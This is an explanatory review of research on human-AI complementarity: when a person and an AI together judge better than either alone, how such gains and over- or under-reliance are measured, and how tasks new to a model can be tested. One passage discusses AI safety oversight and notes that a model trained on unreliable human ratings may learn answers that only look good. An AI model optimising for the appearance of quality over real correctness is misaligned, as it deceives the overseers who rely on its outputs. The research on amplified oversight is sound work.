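# Human-AI complementarity in judgement: when AI assistance improves human reasoning on tasks beyond the model's training

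## What complementarity means, and when a task is new to a model

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together judge more accurately than either would alone. Most of the research comes from human-computer interaction, though economists and AI safety researchers now work on it too. The research concerns judgement tasks, in which someone has to commit to an answer that the evidence leaves open, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Experimenters mostly pick tasks where the right answer is known or soon will be, so that they can score the judgements.

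### Augmentation and complementarity

In this literature, a human-AI team is a person who makes the final judgement after seeing or consulting an AI's output. The word "team" suggests more give and take than the experiments usually involve. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and the person then decided.

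Two comparisons tell us whether the arrangement was worth the trouble. If the team does better than the person alone, that is augmentation. If it does better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone, that is complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. (A fixed rule that merges the two answers can achieve complementarity too, with nobody consulting anybody.)

Suppose a person gets 65% of cases right, an AI gets 75%, and the person with the AI's help gets 72%. This is augmentation, because the help made the person more accurate, but it is not complementarity, because the AI alone was more accurate still. In an experiment on classifying pictures of birds that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. This is complementarity, because people with the AI did better than either did alone.

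Which comparison matters depends on the available options. Where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, using the AI alone is not an option, so it makes sense to look for augmentation. Augmentation is also much easier to find, since on average the experiments in that collection showed it without complementarity.

Complementarity has limits as a standard, even where it is the right one. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is purely relative, so an unskilled person and a bad model can achieve it by performing less badly together than either does alone. It can also be measured only after the fact. A doctor who disagrees with the software about a current patient can't use a complementarity score to decide which of them to believe, because the score depends on right answers that nobody has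 yet.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In the invented example, the team scores 72% even though the AI alone scores 75%. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the person and the AI are both right on 50, only the AI is right on 25, only the person is right on 15, and neither is right on 10. Someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would score 90. If the person accepts the AI's answer in 17 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own in 5 of the 15 where only they are right, the team scores 50 + 17 + 5, or 72.

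The 8 cases in which the person turned down a correct answer from the AI are under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right and the person is wrong. The 10 cases in which the person gave up a correct answer are over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong and the person would have been right alone. Compared with always accepting the AI's recommendation, the person corrected 5 wrong answers and replaced 8 correct ones with wrong ones, which accounts for the whole three-point gap.

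Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, trace both ideas to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on automation, and credit Lee and See (2004) with defining appropriate reliance as trust that matches what a system can do. Papers still differ on what counts as relying too much on AI. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, count every agreement with a wrong AI answer as "overtrust", including cases where the person would have made the same mistake unaided. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use "detrimental reliance" when the person and the AI both start out wrong and the final answer is wrong, and reserve "detrimental over-reliance" for cases where the person started out right. The narrower usage is more informative because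 it covers only cases where the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one.

The same person can make both errors. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes an experiment at MIT in which radiologists used a diagnostic tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them. On average, seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. They frequently overrode the tool when its predictions were confident, and frequently abandoned better judgements of their own when its predictions were uncertain. Telling these doctors to trust the tool more would correct the first problem but worsen the second.

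### From Meehl's formulas to human-AI teams

Comparisons between experts and machines began with simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on clinical prediction, in which a trained person weighs up the case, and statistical prediction, in which a formula does. He found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to the passages that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

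One of those studies already included a human-machine team. Fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 students entering college. The formula used two numbers, an aptitude-test score and the student's high-school rank. The counsellors had both numbers, several other test results and an interview of at least 45 minutes, but their average error was larger than the formula's. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction, they still tended to do worse than the formula, although this result was only borderline statistically significant.

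Meehl nonetheless saw a place for the clinician, and illustrated it with a broken leg. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they hardly ever came up in the data behind it, which doesn't make it a bad formula. Campagner and colleagues state the general condition that there must be some cases in which the person is right and the algorithm wrong, and they describe such cases as relatively uncommon. This is awkward because hunches are common, and a person with permission to overrule the formula for a broken leg can also overrule it for a hunch.

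Recent work on AI assistance often takes its definition of complementary performance from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a paper for the 2021 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. A team achieves complementary performance when it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed studies that recommended giving people explanations of an AI's advice. The explanations improved people's accuracy, but in all but possibly one of the studies, the AI alone would have done better still. When people guessed others' income bracket, for instance, they were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with help, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Bansal and colleagues proposed that teams should aim for complementary performance, and ran experiments in which they matched the AI's accuracy to that of the participants, to leave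 room for each to correct the other.

### Three senses of "new to the model"

The broken leg is a small example of a larger problem, that of cases unlike those a model learned from. The range and mix of cases from which a model's training examples came is its training distribution, and a case that differs systematically from them is out of distribution. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) say that people and models err differently partly because people gather experience of a task over a lifetime, while a model has only its training cases until somebody updates it. Unfamiliar cases therefore look like a promising place for people to add something. But "new to the model" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

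The population may have shifted. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict reoffending from the records of older defendants and then has to judge younger ones. The question and the form of the answer stay the same, but patterns that held for people of fifty may fail for people of twenty. Ordinary tests miss this because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test cases, which ensures that the two sets resemble each other.

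A model may also be unreliable at the kind of task, whatever the population. The radiologists' tool could read a scan, but Autor and Manyika note that it could not use the medical histories and conversations that radiologists also use. Diagnosing a patient was therefore a different task from the one the tool could do, even if every scan resembled those it was trained on. A model can be less reliable on some cases even within a single task. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 about which it was least confident. All the sentences came from the same pool, so a shift in population does not explain the drop.

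Finally, the answer may not have been known when the model was trained, as with who will win next year's election or whether an open conjecture is true. The model can't have memorised the answer, so it has to work it out. Many ordinary predictions are like this. Nobody yet knows whether a particular defendant will reoffend, but a model may have been trained on thousands of similar defendants whose later conduct is on file. A question can therefore be of a familiar kind even though its answer is unknown. Conversely, the younger defendants' records may be years old and complete, yet unlike anything the model has seen.

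The standard definition of complementarity does not help here because, as Ferrario and colleagues observe, current formulations do not specify how far a team's success should hold when the data change. For example, a score of 90% on one collection of birds does not show how well the team would do on another.

### Why the line blurs for language models

Researchers who train a small model themselves know exactly where its training distribution ends, for example because they left out younger defendants. Nobody outside the company can know this about a large commercial language model, because its training text runs to trillions of words and developers mostly don't disclose its contents or proportions. A question that looks obscure may closely resemble one in a thesis or forum thread, and a test that looks new may already be in the training text, along with its answers.

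Even a full list of a model's training data would not settle whether a task is new to it. A newly written exam question on contract law does not appear in the training text, but a lot of other writing on contract law does, so the wording is new and the skill probably isn't. Calling a task "out of distribution" for a language model is therefore usually an inference, and the evidence for it can be strong or weak. Dates provide some of the stronger evidence. If an event happened after the developer stopped collecting text, the model cannot have memorised the outcome, though it may have read a great deal about similar events, and a model with web access may look the answer up.

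People can also mistake their own unfamiliarity with a task for the model's. An oncologist may see a particular mutation once in a career, while a model may have been trained on every published report of it. In one of the studies that Bansal and colleagues list, online workers who tried to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. The task was hard and probably unfamiliar for the workers, but routine for a model that had learned from such reviews. The broken leg is the opposite case, new to the model but familiar to people, since any neighbour would see its importance at once. The difficulty of a task for a person is therefore no evidence that the person will have anything to add.

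### Who needs an answer

Economists treat the problem as a choice between automating a decision and assisting the person who makes it. In a literature review, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) credits Acemoglu and Restrepo with distinguishing machines that take over human tasks from technologies that create tasks for people, and Agrawal and colleagues with distinguishing machine prediction from human judgement. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), complementarity is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person, and this window narrows as the person and the AI share more evidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided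 the rest, showing those people the AI's prediction added a negligible gain.

In this debate, "augmentation" can also mean a style of use, such as refining a draft together with the AI. Anthropic (2025) used the word this way when it reported automation patterns in 77% of transcripts from its programming interface and augmentation in 12%. The 12% figure does not measure whether anyone's judgement improved.

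The matter is more pressing for people who supervise AI systems. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through human ratings of its answers, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that this feedback may become unreliable as models surpass the people who give it. If raters cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, training rewards answers for looking good. Amplified oversight is the attempt to use AI to help human judgement keep up with the models. Individual human raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were already behind, with 75.1% accuracy, more than twelve percentage points below the AI fact-checker. Supervisors in that position need to know whether a person still adds anything, and on which cases.

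Researchers give three main answers. One is to combine human and model judgements, because people and models make mistakes on different cases. Another is to leave the decision to the stronger model, because people who can overrule it correct fewer wrong answers than they introduce. A third is to redesign the assistance so that people get evidence, argument or feedback they can work with, instead of a verdict to accept or reject.

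## How a gain from human-AI work is measured

All three answers rest on claims about which cases the person and the AI each get right, and researchers can't test those claims with overall accuracy alone. If a person is right 65% of the time and an AI 70%, they may be failing on quite different cases, or on nearly the same ones, which would leave neither able to help the other much. To find out, researchers have to give both the same cases and compare their answers one by one.

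### Four outcomes for each case

When a person and an AI answer the same case, both may be right, only the person may be right, only the AI may be right, or neither may be right. The table below shows the number of cases with each outcome in an invented set of 1,000, first for a person working alone and then for the same person with AI assistance. The AI's answers are the same in both columns.

| | Person alone | Person with assistance |
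|---|---|---|
| Both right | 520 | 620 |
| Only the person right (opportunity) | 130 | 75 |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 180 | 80 |
| Neither right | 170 | 225 |
| Person's accuracy | 65% | 69.5% |
| AI's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Correction rate | 43% | 25% |
| Oracle's accuracy | 83% | 77.5% |

These measures use the person's judgements made without the AI. The opportunity (Ω) is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, here 13%. The risk (R) is the share in which the person is wrong and the AI is right, here 18%. The notation comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The correction rate is how often the person is right among the cases the AI gets wrong, here 130 out of 300, or 43%. The opportunity equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the correction rate (30% × 43% = 13%), so it can shrink because the AI has improved or because the person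 is right in a smaller share of the cases the AI gets wrong.

Routing means deciding case by case whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. An oracle is an imagined perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever either source has one and so fails only where both are wrong. If B is the share of cases that both get right, then:

- the AI's accuracy is B + R = 52% + 18% = 70%
- the person's accuracy is B + Ω = 52% + 13% = 65%
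- the oracle's accuracy is B + Ω + R = 83%

The oracle beats the AI by Ω, the opportunity, and the person by R, the risk. The better source is the one the oracle beats by less, so the oracle's gain over it is min(Ω, R), which is 13 points here.

A real router makes mistakes. Switching from the AI's answer to the person's adds a correct answer if only the person was right and loses one if only the AI was. Suppose the router switches on 100 cases, and that only the person was right on 40 of them and only the AI on 30. The net gain is ten correct answers, or one percentage point out of a possible 13.

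The opportunity also depends on how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. If their mistakes were independent, the person would be right on 65% of the AI's errors, so the opportunity would be 65% × 30% = 19.5% of cases. Both would be wrong on 35% × 30% = 10.5%. In the table, both are wrong on 17% of cases, which is 6.5 points more, so the opportunity falls by the same amount, to 13%.

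### How a rising average can hide a loss

With assistance, the person's accuracy rises from 65% to 69.5%, which is augmentation. The person gets 100 more cases right where the AI was right, but 55 fewer where it was wrong. This lowers the correction rate from 43% to 25% and the oracle from 83% to 77.5%. If a study reported only accuracy, the assistance would look like a success because neither drop would appear.

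Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the person's role. If their answer is final and nobody would have used the AI alone, getting 45 more cases right is a real improvement. If their job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the assistance has made them worse at it. It has also made their answers less useful to combine with the AI's afterwards, because they repeat more of the information in the AI's answers. A study of assistance should therefore report the person's accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. It should also use the same comparison AI in every condition, so that the set of cases the AI gets wrong stays the same.

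### Comparing studies with Hedges' g

Experiments score people in different units, such as percentage correct, error in a predicted house price or a rating of quality. To pool the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one into Hedges' g, the difference between the team's average score and a baseline average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Hedges' g also includes a small correction because this ratio comes out too high in small samples. For augmentation, the baseline is the person alone. For complementarity, it is the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better on average.

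Suppose that scores in the worked example vary between participants with a standard deviation of 10 points. Without the correction, g is (69.5 − 65) / 10 = +0.45 against the person alone and (69.5 − 70) / 10 = −0.05 against the AI. The same experiment can show a positive effect or a slightly negative one, depending on the baseline. Across their whole collection, Vaccaro and colleagues found +0.64 against the person alone and −0.23 against the better of the person or the AI alone.

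Dividing by the standard deviation makes studies comparable, but it also makes the same improvement look larger in a more uniform group. A gain of five points gives a g of 0.5 if the standard deviation of participants' scores is 10 points and 1.0 if it is 5. Some experiments measured accuracy on 500 images and others on 15, and the weighting in the meta-analysis does not account for this difference. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published, but no such signs for complementarity. Results varied between experiments far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

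The measured gain also depends on the baseline. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares each participant with the better of the AI's score and that participant's own unaided score. It reports the share of participants who beat this baseline and the average margin. This is a stricter test than comparing group averages. Suppose half the participants score 60% alone, half score 80%, and the AI scores 70%. The better of the two group averages is 70%, but the individual baselines average 75%, because the weaker half are compared with the AI's 70% and the stronger half with their own 80%.

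An average over a session can hide change within it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Someone who spends the first half of such a session learning when to trust the AI, and uses it well in the second half, gets a mediocre average score.

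### What an ideal decision-maker could achieve

Oracle accuracy includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin is right on half of the AI's errors. Pairing the AI in the worked example with a coin would give an opportunity of 15% and an oracle accuracy of 85%. That is higher than the 83% with the person, even though nobody could gain anything by consulting a coin.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a more realistic ceiling. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. The decision-maker knows how often each source is right on cases that look like this one, and picks the answer with the better expected score. The expected score from choosing this way is the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is what the same decision-maker would get by committing in advance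 to one source for every case, which is the accuracy of the better source. The difference between the two is the most that anyone choosing between the answers could expect to gain, and in the coin example it is zero.

Suppose the 1,000 questions are yes-or-no questions about photographs, so the unassisted person and the AI disagree on 310 of them. In 100 of these the photograph is blurred, and the person is right on 90. In the other 210 it is sharp, and the AI is right on 170. The ideal decision-maker follows the person on blurred photographs and the AI on sharp ones. Adding the 520 questions that both get right, this gives 520 + 90 + 170 = 780 correct answers, or 78%. That is 8 points above the AI alone and 5 points below the oracle. The last 5 points are out of reach because nothing visible marks the 50 questions on which the ideal decision-maker follows the wrong answer.

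Suppose two participants both score 74%, 4 points below the benchmark, for different reasons. Anna follows the AI on 210 of the disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but sometimes on the wrong ones. Ben has noticed that the AI is bad at blurred photographs but still trusts it too much. He follows it on all 210 sharp photographs and on 50 of the blurred ones.

Guo and colleagues separate the reasons for a shortfall by calculating what the ideal decision-maker would score if it had to follow the AI as often as the participant did. At Anna's rate that score is still 78%, so her whole shortfall is what they call discrimination loss, the points lost by failing to distinguish cases where the AI is better from cases where the person is. At Ben's rate it is 74%, so his whole shortfall is reliance loss, the points lost by following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Each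 has lost half of the 8 points available. Telling them to trust the AI less would help Ben, but Anna needs help recognising when the AI is better than she is.

This distinction changed the reading of a well-known result. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people accept the AI's answers too readily. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the part of that experiment that used law-school admission test questions. They found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. The teams had outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, as Bansal and colleagues reported, but had achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues also looked at an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the benchmark was barely above the performance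 of the AI alone. Calculating the benchmark beforehand would have shown that no explanation or interface could produce much complementarity in that experiment.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text or image, because nobody can observe how often each source is right on a case that occurs only once. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded answers as if they were the whole truth. This gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which raises the benchmark towards the oracle and can make discrimination loss look larger than it is. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which errs in the other direction, and report that their conclusions held.

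The same idea can be used to value a single piece of evidence. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) values a finding in a radiologist's written report by how much it raises the best result a doctor could achieve when they already have an image model's risk score. If the score already reflects a finding, that finding has no value by this measure, even if it is medically important.

### Could participants have done better?

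An ideal decision-maker is a fair standard only if participants had the information to match it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that participants usually lack it. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of these, the task had a right answer that participants could be unsure of, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response.

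Their example is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants learn that a model predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they see its "confidence" in each prediction. They don't learn how often flights run late, or exactly what the confidence figure measures. If participants follow many wrong predictions, the researchers may call this over-reliance, but they can't tell whether the participants reasoned badly or made sensible guesses about the missing information that differed from the researchers' own.

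Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by how they turn out. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Likewise, following an AI that is right nine times in ten is not a mistake when the AI turns out to be wrong, unless there was some sign that this case was different. Counting over-reliance case by case therefore describes what went wrong, but showing that the person was at fault takes a further argument. In 25 of the 39 studies, the rule for rewarding participants also differed from the rule for judging them, so people who did what they were paid to do could still look biased.

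The objection defeats the explanation based on human bias, at least for most of the studies in the sample, but it doesn't affect comparisons of scores. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, and those with it score higher, then the AI helped, whatever the participants understood. The finding that teams on average score below the better of the human or the AI working alone also still holds.

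Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants how the AI's answers relate to the truth, for instance by showing them examples with the right answers. This is a problem for unfamiliar tasks, because someone using an AI on a truly new kind of case can't get this information from anyone. Supplying it in an experiment removes part of the difficulty the experiment was meant to study. A reasonable compromise would be to tell participants how the AI performs on familiar cases and warn them that the coming ones may differ. The ideal decision-maker in the analysis should then be given only the same information.

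### Skill with AI and skill alone

A person's accuracy when working with an AI depends on both how good they are at the task and how good they are at using the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimates the two separately. It uses data from ChatBench, in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The paper applies item response theory, a method common in exam design, which estimates people's abilities and the questions' difficulties together so that someone who happened to get hard questions does not look less able. It estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

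This two-ability model predicted answers held back from it better than a single-ability model. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, rising to 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, for whom the measurement is more precise. People who were better at solving physics problems alone therefore tended to be better at solving them with an AI, but not always. The spread in ability was also 59% smaller when people worked with the AI.

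On average, people gained 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. (An earlier version, Riedl and Weidmann (2025), reported gains of 29 and 23 points.) These gains are measured against the person working alone, so they are augmentation, although the paper calls them synergy.

Riedl and Weidmann tried to rule out copying by looking at questions that the AI could not solve by itself. People still did better on these with the AI than without it, which copying its usual answer can't explain. They also looked at questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong alone. On these, people with above-average skill at working with AI scored about 7 points higher than an oracle would. An oracle only chooses between the two existing answers, so it can't be right when both are wrong, whereas a person and an AI working together can reach an answer that neither started with. The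 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 13.5 points.

As a check, Riedl and Weidmann applied the method to data from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants saw the AI's advice but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it, so the method does not always show a gain on such questions.

Another possible explanation is that people who do well on questions the AI can't solve are skilled at asking rather than judging. A question counts as unsolvable for the AI if the AI fails it when asked directly, but a person may get a right answer from the same model by rephrasing the question or breaking it into steps. This explanation fits the finding that people whose messages took more account of what the AI knew got better replies and better scores with it, but did not score detectably better alone. Riedl and Weidmann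 had language models rate how much the messages took this into account, and they acknowledge that the data can't show whether doing so caused the better results.

### Choices in the design of an experiment

Researchers have to decide whether participants answer before they see the AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the judge-advisor design, in which the participant makes a prediction, sees the AI's prediction and then makes a final one. The first answer shows what the person would have said alone, so researchers can identify over-reliance and under-reliance on individual cases. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, or may think harder than they would in everyday use, where the advice is often on the screen from the start. Researchers can instead show the case and the advice together and compare the results with those of a separate group that gets no advice.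 This is closer to everyday use, but it yields only group averages.

Fogliato and colleagues tried both orders in an experiment on predicting re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the experiment in 2024 and found that the best attainable score differed between the two orders, so equal accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people used the advice equally well.

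Another choice is whether to score individuals or majority votes. If three people are each right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 72% of the time. For seven people it is 80%. Real people share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it is large enough to reverse a result. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, one dataset had about seven unassisted ratings per question and about three assisted ones, because it included leftover data from an earlier collection. Assistance looked harmful until the researchers removed the extra ratings. Majority votes also measure what a panel could add to an AI, while most real decisions with an AI's help involve one person. If several people vote, a fair comparison also lets the AI answer several times.

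The four-cell table requires the person, the AI and the team to answer the same questions in the same format. The result also depends on which questions are chosen. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* admitted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because people can add little where the AI is nearly always right. That makes sense for studying complementarity, but we cannot infer from such a collection how often people could correct an AI in ordinary work.

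Researchers can easily overlook time when they measure a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues urge them to report how long the work took and what it cost. If assistance raises accuracy by three points but doubles the time per case, the assisted person should be compared with an unassisted person who also gets twice the time, or with two unassisted people. Assistance that halves the time without changing accuracy may be well worth having, though an analysis of accuracy alone would show no effect.

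The AI used for comparison should have the same tools as the AI that assists people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the assistants had no web search, while the comparison AI could search on two factual datasets. A team that trails the AI in such a comparison may do so because its assistant is worse, even if its members use that assistant well. If instead the participants may search the web and the AI may not, the comparison overstates the contribution of human judgement, because some of it comes from search.

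Measuring how people perform without AI has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that participants in the group without AI may still encounter it through search engines or use a commercial model after hours. This makes the AI being tested look less helpful than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a developer may update the model during a study, so that early and late participants work with different systems. It recommends keeping the model version fixed and monitoring what participants actually use.

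### Testing whether a task is new to the AI

None of these measures shows whether a gain would hold on tasks unfamiliar to the AI. To test that, researchers need cases they have reason to think are new to it, and each way of getting such cases has a weakness.

The easiest test is to hold out whole domains. Researchers develop a routing rule on some datasets and try it on others, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* did by holding out two of its eight datasets. This shows whether the rule works in other domains, but not whether the held-out material is new to the underlying language model, whose training text may include it.

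Researchers can also write new questions and keep them unpublished, though the skill they test may still be familiar to the model, as with the exam question on contract law. If the researchers keep only the questions that an AI fails, that selection will make the AI look weak and the opportunity for people to contribute look large. A question also stops being secret once somebody sends it to a model whose developer keeps the text for training.

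Questions that resolve after the training cutoff give the best protection against memorised answers. But they are often of a kind familiar to the model from training, and researchers may have to wait months for the results. If participants answer long after the cutoff, they may beat the AI because they have read more recent news. A search tool would give the AI the same advantage, so this is poor evidence that people judge new situations better.

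Researchers have the most control when they create the shift deliberately, by training a model on one population and testing it on another, as with the older and younger defendants. In practice, this limits them to small models they can train themselves and to shifts they thought of. Results from such models may not carry over to a language model trained on a far wider range of text.

Complementarity can appear on shifted cases simply because the AI got worse. Suppose that the person scores 65%, the AI 80% and the team 75% on familiar cases, and that these scores become 65%, 60% and 67% on shifted cases. The team now beats both the person and the AI, but its score has fallen by 8 points, and the AI's help adds only 2 points to the person's score instead of 10. A study that reports only whether the team beat both would make this look like good news about people and AI on new tasks, so studies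 should report all the scores for familiar and shifted cases side by side.

### Testing reasoning apart from copied answers

A higher score with an AI may mean that the person reasoned better, or only that they passed on the AI's better answer. The *Principles and Guidelines* make the general point that scores can rise with AI without any improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. The correction rate gives some evidence of people's own reasoning while the AI is still present, because they can't correct the AI's errors by copying its answers. But a low correction rate does not prove that people have stopped reasoning, since they may have thought about the case and found the AI's mistaken argument convincing.

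A more direct test is to take the AI away. Some participants practise on a set of problems with an AI, and others practise on the same set without one. Everyone then solves different problems alone, so that no one can succeed by remembering answers. If those who practised with the AI do better, they have learned something other than the practice answers.

The group that practises without AI is essential because, as *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out, testing people after they have used an AI does not show what they would have learned without it. Suppose two groups both start at 50%. One practises with an AI and scores 80% during practice and 58% alone afterwards. The other practises without it and scores 60% during practice and 62% alone afterwards. Researchers who studied only the first group would report that using the AI had improved people's unaided reasoning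 by 8 points, when in fact those people had learned less than they would have from ordinary practice.

Researchers have to judge how different the new problems should be from the practice problems. If the new problems share the structure of the old ones, participants can solve them with a memorised method. If they are very different, hardly anyone improves after an hour's practice of any kind, so we learn little from finding no difference. A test on the same afternoon may also measure gains that disappear within a month, but if the test is held a month later, some participants drop out and the comparison group has more time to use AI on their own.

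People whose gains disappear when they work without the AI did not necessarily copy its answers. Someone may reason well about a budget with a spreadsheet and badly without one, because the spreadsheet holds intermediate results that they can't keep in their head. Similarly, someone could think a problem through with an AI, question its suggestions and reach a sound conclusion that they could not have reached alone. The assisted score may be the one that matters for people who will always have the AI available, but the unaided score matters for students, for anyone whose tools may fail, and for people whose job is to judge the AI itself.

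## The case for combining: people and models make different mistakes

Combining a person's judgement with a model's can be worthwhile even if the person is less accurate. For example, if a valuer overprices the houses that a pricing model underprices, the average of the two figures can be closer to the truth than either. The idea predates modern AI. Hemmer and colleagues cite work from 1995 in which Sanders and Ritzman found that combining statistical forecasts with those of people who knew the context could improve accuracy.

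### How correlated errors reduce the gain

Suppose that the model's pricing errors have a standard deviation of $100,000 and the valuer's $125,000, and that neither is too high or too low on average. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. Writing σ for the standard deviations, with M for the model and V for the valuer, the best weight to put on the valuer's figure is

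w = (σ_M² − ρσ_Mσ_V) / (σ_M² + σ_V² − 2ρσ_Mσ_V)

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the valuer | Error with the best weights | Error with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | $78,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.4 | 32% | $92,000 | $94,000 |
| 0.7 | 15% | $99,000 | $104,000 |
| 0.8 | 0% | $100,000 | $107,000 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, adding the weaker source cuts the error by 22%. At a correlation of 0.7, the best possible gain is 1%, and a plain average does worse than the model alone. At 0.8, the valuer adds nothing, because 0.8 is the ratio of the two error sizes (100/125). The weaker source gets a positive weight only when the correlation is below that ratio, so a much weaker source has to be much more independent to help. Above the ratio, the formula gives the valuer a negative weight, which moves the combined estimate away from the valuer's figure. This reduces the error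 in theory, but few people would know the correlation precisely enough to try it.

### People and networks on noisy pictures

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out the same trade-off for questions with several possible answers. They distorted 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, ovens and boats, each at four levels of noise. Then 145 people sorted the pictures and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same pictures and gave a probability for every category.

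The statistical model assumes that each source scores every category and that the right category tends to score higher. It gets a network's scores directly from the network's probabilities, and infers a person's scores from the category they chose and how confident they were. (An earlier method, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), used only the person's choice.) The model also estimates how strongly the two sources' scores are correlated. Once fitted to pictures with known labels, it uses both answers to calculate the most probable category for each new picture.

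The scores of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. A second opinion therefore added more new information when it came from the other kind of source.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual sense. A person paired with a network has to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is usually harder than beating the better single source. Whether it does depends on the correlations and on how strong each source is, meaning how far the right category's score tends to stand out from the noise. If h and m are the strengths of the person and the network, the accuracy of each pair rises with the quantity beside it:

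- person and network: (h² + m² − 2ρ_HM·hm) / (1 − ρ_HM²)
- two people: 2h² / (1 + ρ_HH)
- two networks: 2m² / (1 + ρ_MM)

If scores correlate at 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks, which roughly matches the estimates, a person paired with a network beats two networks only if the person is at least 72% as strong as the network. The mixed pair beats two people only if the network is at least 79% as strong as the person. If people's and networks' scores were uncorrelated, these thresholds would fall to 41% and 48%. AlexNet, the weakest network in the experiment, was sometimes below the threshold, and a person then did better with a second person than with AlexNet.

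Using confidence also made the combination more accurate. On the noisiest pictures, combining only the categories that the person and the network chose gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Adding their confidence, and correcting for the categories each tended to mix up, raised this to 74.8%. The networks' confidence contributed most, partly because they rated all 16 categories and people rated only the one they chose.

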